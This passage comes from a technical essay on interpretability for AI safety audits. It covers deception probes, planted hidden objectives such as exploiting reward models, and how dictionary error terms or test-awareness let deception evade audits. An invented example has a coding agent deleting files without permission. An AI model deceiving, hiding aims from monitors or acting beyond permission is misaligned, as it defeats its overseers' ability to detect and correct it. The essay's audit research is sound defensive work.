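The last figure is inflated, because the highest of 16 scores will be partly luck. To measure the effect of luck, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance, so luck explains only part of the score. They also generated a dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the generic one on 12 of the 16 datasets, but it was among the top three probes on only eight.

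The sixteen names probably do not stand for sixteen separate mechanisms. The scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at 0.84 or more. The probe for counterfeits behaved differently from all the others.

The generic probe performed worst on lies about facts that the model knew. Its AUC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while the best targeted probe reached 0.697. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It answered truthfully about software faults, but the generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

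The experiment does not settle whether a single probe could cover all ten datasets, though the title suggests that none could. Probes trained on a single dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contain what a linear probe needs. The next step is to train one probe on examples from all ten. If that probe failed while the separate probes succeeded, it would be good evidence of a representability problem for linear probes.

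*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. It compares lies that Llama-3.1-70B told when instructed to lie with lies it told in response to an incentive in the situation.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on instructed lies | Accuracy on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 100% | 89.3% |
| Spontaneous lies | 98.0% | 93.4% |

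The probe trained on spontaneous lies does well on both spontaneous and instructed lies, so there is little need for a second probe. Most earlier research trained probes on instructed lies, which seems to be the worse choice for a single probe.

The results were different for the finer question of whether the model made something up or left something out. A probe trained on instructed lies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous lies correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

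Detection and steering also worked best at different places in the text. Probes worked best on the tokens of the model's answer. At the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, a probe could barely detect spontaneous lies (53%, where 50% is guessing). Yet the directions Luikham computed at that token steered the model best. On prompts that tempted the model to leave things out, one of them cut the average omission score from 49.7 to 17.4 out of 100. A direction can evidently change whether a model lies even if it doesn't reveal whether the model is about to lie. These results come from one model, and another language model judged which answers were deceptive.

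### Audits with more than one tool

Probes need labelled examples of what they are meant to detect. An auditor who asks whether anything at all is wrong with a model may have no such examples. Unsupervised tools such as dictionaries ought to be most useful in these audits.

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace influences between the features of a replacement model. Error terms make up the difference between the replacement and the original network, so the outputs match exactly, but nobody has described what those terms contain. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. Barez and colleagues report that training the replacements for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours.

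To test whether audits work, researchers can plant a problem in a model and ask others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, then gave it to four teams who did not know about this objective. Three teams uncovered it, using between them dictionary features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, failed.

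Dictionaries succeeded in this exercise, but Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, had proved a good baseline. This makes the dictionaries' success less impressive, because semantic search needs no simplified model of the network. However, it does require the training data, which outside auditors rarely have.

In more recent work, language models use the tools to carry out the audit themselves. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave these auditing models no clear advantage. Internal tools have done better on planted triggers. Barez and colleagues describe models whose deceptive behaviour was missed by standard tests but could be detected from their activations.

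### From "we found no deception circuit" to "the network is safe"

Suppose that an audit finds nothing. A developer might then argue as follows:

1. On the test inputs, the simplified model gives nearly the same outputs as the network.
2. A search of the simplified model finds no part that produces deception.
3. So the simplified model has no such part.
4. So the network has none either.
5. So the network will not deceive anyone.

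Step 3 depends on how thorough the search was. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds no problem with any of them. The team could still have missed a feature that contributes to deception, because its description seemed harmless and they never examined it.

Step 4 can fail even if the search was perfect. Write the activation as h = ĥ + e, where ĥ is the dictionary's reconstruction and e is the error. Suppose that a later layer triggers deceptive behaviour when the activation is large along some direction d. What that layer responds to is

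d·h = d·ĥ + d·e

If the signal is entirely in the second term, no feature in the dictionary carries it, and the usual measures of quality would not reveal the omission. Suppose the average squared size of an activation is 100 and the dictionary misses 19 of that, roughly the share the chat dictionary missed in the experiment on refusals. Missing a deception signal with a squared size of 1, present on one token in 10,000, adds only 0.0001 to the average error, so training puts almost no pressure on the dictionary to learn a feature for it.

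If the researcher runs the simplified model without e, it behaves honestly on the inputs where the network deceives. The two still agree on ordinary text, so the simplified model passes the check in step 1. If the researcher keeps e, as in attribution graphs, the simplified model reproduces the deception exactly, but the cause is in e, which has no description. In both cases, the first three steps can be true while the fourth is false.

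The example is invented, but some evidence suggests that the danger is real. In the DeepMind experiment, leaving out the error did the most harm on unfamiliar prompts, where an auditor most needs the information. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that dictionaries recovered only 9% of the known features in a synthetic test. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that changing only the random seed changes many of the features a dictionary learns, so a second dictionary might fill some of the gaps.

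Barez and colleagues treat this as part of a wider "proxy fidelity" problem. Two networks can give the same output through different internal steps, so a replacement model may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, or miss some of the original's. Even a perfect match on outputs would not justify step 4. The audit supports only the claim that nobody found a deception mechanism in the replacement, and they call this claim "far from a useful guarantee" where safety is critical. They suggest testing replacements with interchange interventions and looking for a mathematical bound on how far the two computations can differ when reconstruction is good. In the meantime, they recommend that reports specify how much of the network the search covered.

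A weakness of step 5 is that a network might deceive people using general-purpose mechanisms, such as those it uses to write fiction or play a role, and have no separate part for deception.

### Whether several weak tools are enough

Few auditors would rely on a single search. Barez and colleagues report the argument that partial understanding, combined with strong behavioural safeguards, may already be enough for general AI services, though they would make exceptions for high-stakes uses. Marks similarly thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

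A small calculation shows when this reply works. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and has a tool that would find such an aim 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%

If three such tools fail independently, all three would miss the aim only 6.4% of the time, and the chance that the model has the aim when none of them finds it falls to about 0.7%. But if all three depend on the same dictionary, and the aim lies in the dictionary's reconstruction error, they will tend to fail together. In the worst case, the second and third tools add no information, and the chance stays at 4.3%.

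An audit's reliability therefore depends heavily on whether its tools miss different things. A feature search and an attribution graph built on the same features largely miss the same things. A probe trained on the raw activations can detect what a feature dictionary leaves out, but only if there are suitable examples to train it on. Behavioural tests and searches of the training data do not depend on a simplified model, but if the audited model recognises a test, it can behave well until the test ends.

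The 60% is also the number in this calculation that auditors know least about. They can estimate it from exercises in which researchers deliberately train an aim into a model, but such an aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

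## Building one simplified model for several questions

Researchers train most feature dictionaries to reconstruct activations, and auditors then use them for questions that weren't part of the training. An alternative is to train for those questions from the start, which requires a rule for choosing between simplified models when none is best on every question.

### Three rules for choosing

Let M be the class of models that are small or readable enough to use, and let e_i(m) be the error of model m on query i. With k queries, every model has k errors. There are three common ways to turn them into a choice:

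- Weighted sum: pick the model with the lowest w₁e₁(m) + … + w_k e_k(m), where the weights say how much each query matters.
- Worst case: pick the model whose largest error is lowest.
- Separate limits: accept a model only if e_i(m) ≤ t_i for every query, where t_i is the tolerance for that query.

A model is on the Pareto front if no other model in the class does better on one query without doing worse on another. Suppose M contains only three models, with these percentage errors on two queries:

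| Model | Errors | Sum with equal weights | Largest error | Limit of 5% on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10 | 5 | 10 | Fails the second |
| B | 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | Fails both |
| C | 10, 0 | 5 | 10 | Fails the first |

All three are on the Pareto front. If the first query has weight w and the second 1 − w, models A, B and C score 10(1 − w), 6 and 10w. For any w, either A or C scores 5 or less, so no weights select B. A researcher who tried a hundred weights would see only the two extremes and might conclude that no compromise exists. The worst-case rule selects B.

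If the error on each query can be at most 5%, all three models fail. Changing the weights can't help, because it only changes which model in the class is selected. The researcher needs a richer class, perhaps one that allows a few more features and contains a model with a 4% error on each query. That model meets both limits, and the researcher would also select it using equal weights.

The classes of simplified models used in practice are too large to list, so a researcher whose models all fail may not know whether the class contains a good one that training missed. It makes sense to search the existing class thoroughly before taking on the added complexity of a richer one.

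### Errors on different scales

The first two rules also work only if the errors are comparable. The three safety questions defined at the start have limits of 1% disagreement on refusals, 2 percentage points on hazardous knowledge and 0.1% missed cases of a concealed aim. Suppose a model's errors are 1%, 2 points and 0.9%. Applying the worst-case rule would mean improving hazardous knowledge, where the model is within its limit, and ignoring the concealed aim, where it misses nine times as many cases as the limit allows. Dividing each error by its own limit makes the errors comparable, and the model meets every limit exactly when its largest ratio is 1 or less.

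An example from outside language models shows how much can depend on the weights. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) studied small networks that compress recordings of brain activity. Compared with a network trained only to classify the recordings, one also trained to reproduce the signal over time had a squared error 0.11 lower, but the error in its frequency spectrum was 1.75 higher. Adding a training term for the spectrum brought the spectral error 2.2 below that of the classification-only network, but the improvement in squared error disappeared.

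Bindra concludes that one network cannot preserve both, but the evidence is fairly weak. In the last case the squared error was only 0.006 higher than the baseline's, so the network gained on one measure and lost almost nothing on the other. The spectral term also had the same weight, 0.1, in every run, and a different weight might have improved both measures.

### Correcting the pressure of a liquid

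For decades, chemists have had to choose between weighting the questions better and using a richer class of models. When a model that represents each water molecule as one particle reproduces water's structure, its pressure is far too high. Ilg, Mavrantzas and Öttinger (2009), in *Multiscale Modeling and Coarse Graining of Polymer Dynamics*, describe the traditional remedy of adding a weak attraction to the pair potential and refitting it.

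This correction still uses only pair potentials, so improving the pressure makes the structure less accurate. *Optimization of coarse-grained models* (2009) reports that a correction of this kind lowered the pressure of a water model from about 10,800 bar to −64.5 bar, much closer to the detailed model's −184.3 bar, but raised the mismatch in structure from 0.001 to about 0.084.

More recent methods include pressure in the fit. According to *Pressure-Consistent Iterative Boltzmann Inversion for Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics*, two such methods kept structure and density accurate for a range of polymers and molecular liquids. But the compressibility was clearly wrong when the models were too coarse. The number of properties a pair potential can match therefore depends partly on how much detail the particles leave out.

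The other option is to add a term to the model. The volume term that Dunn and colleagues used for heptane corrects the pressure without pushing on any particle. Lesniewski and Noid, in *Insight into the density-dependence of pair potentials for predictive coarse-grained models*, used a simple version for two industrial solvents, dioxane and tetrahydrofuran:

total energy = sum of pair energies + N[ψ₁(V/V₀ − 1) + ψ₂(V/V₀ − 1)²]

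Here V is the volume of the liquid, V₀ is a reference volume, N is the number of molecules, and ψ₁ and ψ₂ are two fitted numbers.

Lesniewski and Noid simulated each solvent at 15 combinations of temperature and density. For dioxane, the best-fitting pair potential changed a lot with density. Yet when they ran the dense liquid with the potential fitted to the low-density liquid, and vice versa, the structure barely changed. Henderson's theorem guarantees that different pair potentials give different structures, but the difference can be too small to matter. Lesniewski and Noid could therefore use the same pair potential at every density and account for the remaining effects of density with the volume term. The volume corrections, which had been inconsistent when each density had its own pair potential, then formed a single curve.

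Potentials transferred less reliably between temperatures. One fitted at 300 K worked well at 380 K, but one fitted at 380 K made the liquid at 300 K too ordered. A researcher who had tested the transfer in only one direction could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### A term for the local surroundings

The volume is one number for the whole sample, so a volume term can't distinguish a dense region from a thin one. That makes it useless at the surface of a liquid. Chemists can instead give each particle an energy that depends on how crowded its own surroundings are:

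total energy = Σ v(R_IJ) over pairs + Σ u(ρ_I) over particles

The local density ρ_I counts the particles near particle I and gives closer ones more weight. In *Progress toward a better BOCS*, Lesniewski, DeLyser and Noid (2026) compared three one-particle models of water, each fitted to forces from a detailed simulation of either liquid water alone or a slab of water with vapour on both sides. The table shows how the models behaved at 300 K, with density and compressibility measured at 1 bar.

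| Form of the model | Fitted to | Density | Compressibility | Surface between liquid and vapour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | Liquid | Evaporates | – | None forms |
| Pairs only | Slab | 28.9% too high | 37.6% too high | Much too wide |
| Pairs and local density | Liquid | 0.1% too low | 27.4% too high | About right |

The model with the local-density term was fitted without surface data, yet it described a surface better than the pair potential that was fitted to one. A more suitable form helped more than relevant data, because the local-density term lets the force between two molecules depend on their surroundings. Two molecules with few neighbours attract each other strongly, with a well about 12 kT deep, and this well disappears when both are crowded.

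The compressibility is still far from correct, and the molecules nearest to each other are less ordered than they should be. The extra term improved the structure only slightly compared with a pair potential run at the correct density. The results also depend heavily on the distance within which neighbours are counted, and Lesniewski and colleagues know of no physical rule for choosing it.

Dutta, Lesniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate coarse-graining of small organic molecules in melts and thin films*, used the same kind of term to model six molecules of the type found in organic displays and solar cells. Their models reproduced the density and pair structure of the bulk liquid and how molecules line up at the surface. They point out that many combinations of pair and local-density terms give exactly the same forces. A chemist who only wants to run the simulation can use any of these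 combinations. For interpretability this would be a serious drawback, because nobody could say what either term does on its own.

A model can also include explicit interactions between three particles. The water model mW has a three-body term that favours tetrahedral arrangements. Its developers fitted the model to the melting point of ice and to the density and heat of vaporisation of water. Rodríguez-López, Khalak and Karttunen (2017), in *Non-conformal coarse-grained potentials for water*, found that mW also reproduced the pair structure well. One of their own pair potentials, fitted to structure alone, matched the structure closely, but a slab of this water evaporated at every temperature they tried.

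However, mW's density stayed nearly constant as the temperature rose, while the detailed model's density fell. Rodríguez-López and colleagues suggest that a water model may have to fit several properties at several temperatures and pressures at once to work under many conditions.

### Fitting at several temperatures

A recent machine-learned model of a small protein does something close to this. *Temperature transferable Machine Learned Coarse Grained model for proteins* describes a model of chignolin, which has ten amino acids, with one particle for each. A neural network outputs the free energy W of an arrangement R at temperature T, and the energy U and entropy S follow from it:

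S = −∂W/∂T and U = W − T ∂W/∂T

The model's forces and energy come from the same function, so they are always consistent with each other. The training loss is a weighted sum of the errors in the two. The researchers trained the model on data from 320 K and 380 K, using about half of the available simulations at each temperature so that it had no more data than either of the single-temperature models they compared it with. The table shows how strongly each model favours the folded protein over the unfolded one, in kilocalories per mole.

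| Model | 300 K | 320 K | 350 K | 380 K | 400 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation | 1.80 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.02 |
| Trained at both temperatures | 2.34 | 2.13 | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Trained at 320 K | 2.55 | 2.49 | 0.70 | −0.63 | −1.52 |
| Trained at 380 K | 3.04 | 2.78 | 2.10 | 0.87 | 0.07 |

The joint model's average error is 0.5, compared with 1.4 and 0.9 for the other two. It is more accurate than the 320 K model even at 320 K. At 380 K, the 380 K model is slightly closer, possibly because the joint model has to fit both temperatures. But the reference values are uncertain by 0.2 to 0.8, so small differences mean little. The joint model's clearest gain is at high temperatures, where the 320 K model wrongly predicts that the protein mostly unfolds.

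None of the three models correctly captured the transition between folded and unfolded. A protein spends very little time between the two states, and matching forces on average rewards accuracy where it spends the most time. The joint model also predicted the wrong heat capacity away from its training temperatures. The researchers fixed this afterwards by adding a term that depends only on temperature, using just 250 snapshots at each additional temperature. Like a volume term, it exerts no force on the particles, so the rest of the model did not change.

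Chemists can also use most of a model unchanged across conditions and vary only a small part. *Bottom-up coarse-grained models with predictive accuracy and transferability* describes one set of interactions for five mixtures of heptane and toluene, with a separate pressure correction for each.

### The same remedies for dictionaries

Karvonen's extra training for dictionaries, which penalised changes in the network's predictions as well as reconstruction error, was a weighted sum of the same kind. It could be extended to safety queries. A dictionary for the three questions above might use the loss

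‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + w₁e₁/t₁ + w₂e₂/t₂ + w₃e₃/t₃

The first two terms are the standard training loss. For refusals, e₁ could be the change in the probability of a refusal when the reconstruction ĥ replaces the activation h. For hazardous knowledge, e₂ could be the change in accuracy on technical questions after ablating whatever produces refusals. For a concealed aim, e₃ could measure whether swapping activations between watched and unwatched runs has the same effect with ĥ as with h.

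It matters that the last two terms involve interventions, because a loss computed only from ordinary outputs can reward a dictionary for getting the right answers with the wrong parts. This may have happened with the dictionaries that Karvonen trained on predictions from the start.

Training directly on the largest ratio of error to limit avoids a problem that can arise from adjusting the query weights during training. In the three-model example, repeatedly raising the weight of any query over its limit would make training jump back and forth between A and C and never settle on B.

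Matryoshka dictionaries are already trained on a combined error across several sizes, so a reader can use the first few features for a broad question and the full dictionary for a detailed one. However, every size has the same target, so the sizes differ only in how much detail they give about one question. To cover the different questions a safety team has, one could give the sizes different targets, for example by requiring the smallest set of features to predict refusals.

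A network's closest equivalent to the volume term would be an addition that corrects one answer and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a dictionary misses part of the signal for harmful intent. A researcher could train a probe on the reconstruction error and add its output to the dictionary's score for that question only. No existing feature would change, so the answers to the other questions would stay the same. The correction would be easy to make, but it wouldn't show how the network computes the missing signal. With a separate probe for every question, the readable part of the model could end up contributing very little to the answers.

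### Different algorithms for different inputs

Some conflicts arise because a network handles different inputs in different ways, so that no single algorithm fits them all. The combined models of Pîslar and colleagues deal with this by giving each algorithm only the inputs it explains:

1. For every candidate algorithm and every pair of inputs, swap the relevant activations in both directions. Record whether the network responds as the algorithm predicts in neither case, one or both.
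2. For each algorithm, collect inputs one at a time, starting with those on which swaps succeed most often. Stop when the success rate would fall below a chosen limit.
3. Assign the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
4. Give any leftover inputs to a trivial model, which makes no claim about the steps between input and answer.

Coverage is the share of inputs that are not assigned to the trivial model. A simplified model that assigned every input to the trivial model would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing, so the method requires a set level of faithfulness and then maximizes coverage.

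Besides the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". The task has 64 possible inputs. A network could work out the brackets first and then apply the outer "not", or it could move the outer "not" inside the brackets, which turns this expression into "X or not Y".

In the tenth of the network's twelve layers, when every swap had to succeed, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, every algorithm and every combination covered all the inputs. The looser limit removes the need for combinations, but the test can then no longer distinguish between rival algorithms.

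Combining algorithms increases coverage but has limitations. The success rate counts only swaps between two inputs in the same group, so it doesn't test what happens when activations move from one group to another. The groups also may not follow any rule that a person could state. With 64 inputs, a reader can look up which algorithm applies, but a language model will constantly receive prompts that aren't on any list. Combining algorithms also can't resolve a conflict between two queries about the same input, because dividing up the inputs leaves both queries in the same group.

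### Choosing the queries and the data

A team that wants one model for several questions should write down the queries, limits and weights before training. Otherwise it can choose them afterwards to suit the model it already has. In the three-model example, a weight of 0.7 on the first query makes A the best model, and a weight of 0.3 makes C the best.

The training data must include the behaviours that the queries cover, even if they are rare. The protein models failed on the transition because their training data lacked it, and machine-learned models of individual atoms have a similar weakness. *Density diversity in training data governs thermodynamic transferability* (2026) reports that a model trained mostly on dense solids made thin carbon dioxide gas clump together, because it overestimated how strongly the molecules attract each other. A second model did best at low densities and got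 worse as the gas approached a liquid state.

Testing requires rare examples too. Suppose the simplified model may miss at most one case in 1,000. Even if it misses nothing in testing, researchers need about 3,000 independent examples of the behaviour to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below that limit, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If the behaviour occurs in one ordinary prompt in 10,000, they would need about 30 million ordinary prompts to collect that many examples, so they would have to produce most of them deliberately.

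### Held-out queries

Machine-learning researchers routinely keep some inputs out of training to test whether a model works on new ones. When they build one simplified model for several questions, they also need to hold out whole questions, because someone will eventually use the simplified model to answer a question it wasn't built for.

The chemists' results include several tests of this kind. The water model with the local-density term had never been fitted to a surface. The chignolin model was built without data from 300, 350 or 400 K, though this tests new conditions more than new questions. *Machine learning coarse-grained potentials of protein thermodynamics* reports that a single potential for twelve proteins also captured structural features of mutated versions of those proteins.

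A team might fit a dictionary to a network's refusals and hazardous knowledge, then test it on deception without further training. The held-out query has to differ enough from the fitted ones to be informative. Natarajan and colleagues' probes for exaggeration and white lies gave very similar scores, so holding out white lies after fitting to exaggeration would be a weak test. Counterfeits would be a harder one. The team also can't keep using the held-out score to choose between dictionaries, because that would make the query part of the fit.

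If the dictionary fails on a query, the next step is to add that query to the loss and retrain at the same size. If the new dictionary meets all the limits, the problem was the original training target. If it meets the new limit only by breaking an old one, and repeated attempts with different weights and starting points end the same way, that is reasonable evidence that dictionaries of that size can't meet all the limits at once. The team would then need a larger dictionary or more than one.

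## Building a simplified model for one question

If no single simplified model meets every limit, a team can build a separate one for each question. A model built for one question can leave out everything that doesn't affect the answer, and the team knows in advance which test it has to pass.

### The procedure

Take an invented example. A company wants to know whether its coding agent will delete a user's files without permission. The work has seven steps:

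1. **Write the query.** The inputs are coding tasks in which the agent could delete files. The interventions swap activations between runs with and without permission. The output is whether the agent deletes anything, and the simplified model may disagree with the network on at most 1% of swaps.
2. **Choose variables that could affect the answer.** The team starts with "the user gave permission" and "the task calls for deletion", and predicts a deletion when both are true.
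3. **Fit the map.** The team looks for the activations that store each variable, using only simple maps, because an unrestricted map can make any algorithm fit.
4. **Test the model under the named interventions**, on inputs that played no part in the fit.
5. **Search for counterexamples.** The team now picks inputs because they might break the model. It finds that the agent deletes files when a note inside the project says "these can go", even though the user never said so.
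6. **Refine the model where it fails.** The team splits "permission" into permission from the user and permission that appears anywhere in the text.
7. **Report the range in which the model holds**, such as English instructions, projects below a certain size and this version of the agent.

The counterexample in step 5 is a failure of the simplified model, but it is also the discovery the company most needed.

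Step 7 is easy to get wrong. If the team defines the range as the inputs on which the model worked, the claim that it works within that range is circular. Freeborn (2026), in *Certifying Learned Variables*, argues that researchers have to fix the range independently of the successes they use to test it. In some parts of physics, they can use theory to do this. For example, a neural network trained on snapshots of a simple magnet learned to summarise each block of atoms by its majority direction, and theory specifies which changes of detail, such as the geometry of the lattice, should not affect the magnet's large-scale behaviour. In glass, a learned quantity called softness is positive for roughly 90% of the particles that are about to move, but researchers have no comparable theory of where that relation should hold.

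For language models, no theory specifies which changes of wording should leave a mechanism unchanged, so the team has to choose a range of wordings before testing and accept the result.

### Refinement guided by counterexamples

Steps 5 and 6 come from program verification, where Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated them in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). A program can have too many states to check one by one, so the method groups them. If at least one state in group A can lead to a state in group B, the simplified program can move from A to B. Grouping can therefore add behaviours but never remove them, so if the simplified program never breaks a rule, the real program never breaks it either.

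When the simplified program breaks the rule, the computer replays the same path in the real program. If the real program can follow that path, it has a bug. Otherwise the path is a spurious counterexample, and the method splits the groups that made it possible.

Suppose a program starts with x = 0, adds 2 at every step and returns to 0 when it reaches 8. We want to check that x is never 5. We can simplify the program by grouping the values of x into low (0 to 3) and high (4 to 7). The simplified program can move from low to high, and the high group contains 5, so x seems able to reach 5. The real program goes 0, 2, 4, 6, 0 and never reaches it. The error came from treating 4 and 5 as the same state, so we split each group into even and odd numbers. Adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, so the simplified program now never enters the group that contains 5.

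A model that records only whether x is even would have been enough to prove this rule. But we can't use it to determine whether x can jump straight from 0 to 4, because both numbers are even.

Clarke and colleagues tested the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches. Each latch stores one bit, so the design could have up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states.

For a safety audit, the main advantage of a simplified model that can only add behaviours is that it cannot omit a violation, though it may produce false alarms. Circuits and feature dictionaries do leave things out, and the omitted part may be the dangerous one.

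### Merging neurons without hiding a violation

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies the same idea to neural networks, to check whether a network's output can ever exceed some limit. The method merges neurons so that the smaller network's output is always at least as large as the original's. If the smaller network stays below the limit, so does the original.

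Here is a version of one of their examples, with simpler output weights. Two inputs between 0 and 1 feed three neurons:

v₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂)

v₂ = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂)

v₃ = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂)

The output is v₁ + v₂ + v₃, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 10. We merge all three neurons by taking the largest weight on each input and adding up the output weights. This gives 3 × max(0, 4x₁ − x₂), which reaches 12 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The original network outputs only 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 on that input, so the counterexample is spurious.

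To choose which neuron to split off, the method multiplies the change that merging made to a neuron's input weight by the change it made to the neuron's value. On this input, the largest product is 3 × 3 = 9 for v₁, 0 for v₂ and 2 × 2 = 4 for v₃. Splitting off v₁ gives

v₁ + 2 × max(0, 4x₁ − x₂)

which is at most 1 + 8 = 9. That proves the claim with two neurons instead of three. To prove that the output never exceeds 8, the method would have to go all the way back to the original network.

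In real networks, some neurons raise the output, some lower it, and many do both. So the method first replaces each neuron with up to four copies that each have a consistent effect, then merges only copies of the same type.

Elboher and colleagues tested this on 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They ran an existing verifier, Marabou, with and without merging, and allowed 20 hours per query.

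| Type of query | Number | Solved without merging | Solved with merging | Median time, without and with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two required properties, checked on every network | 90 | 35 | 58 | 63,671 and 1,045 seconds |
| Whether small changes to the input can change the advice | 900 | 893 | 805 | 15.07 and 0.026 seconds |

The times cover only queries that both versions solved. Merging was much faster on both types of query, but it solved fewer of the second type.

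The amount of detail needed also depended on the question. The final merged networks averaged 104 neurons for the second type of query and 385 for the first, compared with 310 in the original networks (including inputs and outputs). The networks for the first type were larger than the originals because the copying step added so many neurons. They may still be easier to verify, though they are no easier to read. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the method is useful only if it reaches an answer before rebuilding the original network. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) reports that a later version considerably sped up two exact verifiers, especially on difficult problems.

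### Matching only chosen quantities

Chemists have a related idea for questions about averages. By the usual standard, a coarse-grained model is consistent if it gives every arrangement of the reduced particles the right probability. Chennakesavalu, Toomer and Rotskoff (2022), in *Ensuring thermodynamic consistency with invertible coarse-graining*, define a weaker standard. The chemist chooses a set F of measurable quantities, and the model is consistent for F if

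average of f over reconstructed molecules = average of f in the detailed model, for every f in F

"Reconstructed" means a neural network has put the missing atoms back, so researchers can study quantities that the reduced particles cannot represent.

The researchers tested the approach on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule with 22 atoms, which they reduced to six particles. The computer learned which atoms to keep, and they were much the same ones chemists usually keep. At first, the reconstructed molecules took one shape far too often. After the researchers reweighted them by their true probabilities, the molecules had the right mean and variance of potential energy and the right angles between hydrogen atoms, which can't be calculated from the six particles alone.

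However, Chennakesavalu and colleagues trained the model on general targets (reconstruction and forces) rather than on the quantities they later tested. Their experiment shows that reconstruction can let a small model answer a wider range of questions, but not that a shorter list F leads to a smaller or more accurate model. They leave that possibility for later work.

### Finding the causes of one outcome

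Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve build the question into the training in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023). They start from a detailed simulation and one outcome Y, and learn a small model with only Y and one or a few causes Z. They generate data by nudging the simulation's detailed variables at random, then train the small model to minimise the average mismatch between its response to each nudge and the simulation's.

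In the simplest example, each variable in a chain passes its value on to the next, with some noise:

X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y

The method learns that Z equals X₃, because everything that affects Y passes through it. It also learns that the effect of nudges on Z is the sum of the nudges to X₁, X₂ and X₃, because each of them reaches Y in full. So the best place to read the cause is X₃ alone, but one can change it at any of the three. (Detecting and steering lies also worked best at different places in the text.)

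A second example is a ball that rolls with friction in a valley with two hollows and a hump between them. The outcome is which hollow it stops in. The ball's position near the end would predict this best, but the method gives most weight to its speed and position just before the hump, when a nudge can still change the result. A probe trained only to predict the outcome would probably rely on the position near the end, which is less useful for preventing that outcome.

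Concentrating on one outcome can also reduce non-identifiability. Kekić and colleagues prove that there is exactly one perfectly consistent model with a single cause, apart from its scale, if:

- the detailed model is linear with Gaussian noise
- the outcome does not feed back into its causes
- the nudges cover all the candidate variables.

Large neural networks are not linear, so this result does not apply to them directly. The method also needs many runs of the simulation, and because it minimises average error, the small model may be badly wrong about a rare kind of nudge.

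Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended the method to non-linear models and applied it to trained agents. They added small random shifts to each action and looked for what drove the total reward. This revealed biases and ways the agents failed on a pendulum task and in robot table tennis. A version of the uniqueness result still holds, but only when a perfectly consistent small model exists, which the proof does not guarantee for a real agent.

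### Three kinds of guarantee

Testing a circuit on examples doesn't show whether it matches the network on the inputs between them. For a circuit in a small network, researchers can now check those inputs too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* joins a circuit and its network into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier then determines whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a region around the chosen examples. To find a circuit, the method removes components one at a time and keeps each removal only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network.

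The table compares these circuits with those the same search found when it checked only sampled inputs. Size is the number of neurons for digit images and the number of convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other images.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Size, sampled and proved | Search time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 seconds and 50 minutes |
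| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 seconds and 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 seconds and 17 minutes |
| Airport taxiways | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held and were only slightly larger. This guarantee assumes the activations outside the circuit are set to zero. A second guarantee covers all the values those activations can take in a region, and circuits found by setting them to zero or an average met it only 33% to 63% of the time. Current verifiers cannot handle the largest networks, so neither guarantee is yet available for a leading language model.

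Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee something different, which is that the circuit would stay the same if somebody changed a few of the examples used to find it. They delete examples at random, search for the circuit again, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component stays in the circuit only if it turns up in more than a share τ of the searches, with a margin for sampling error. If each example has a probability p of deletion, the circuit is safe against

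r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

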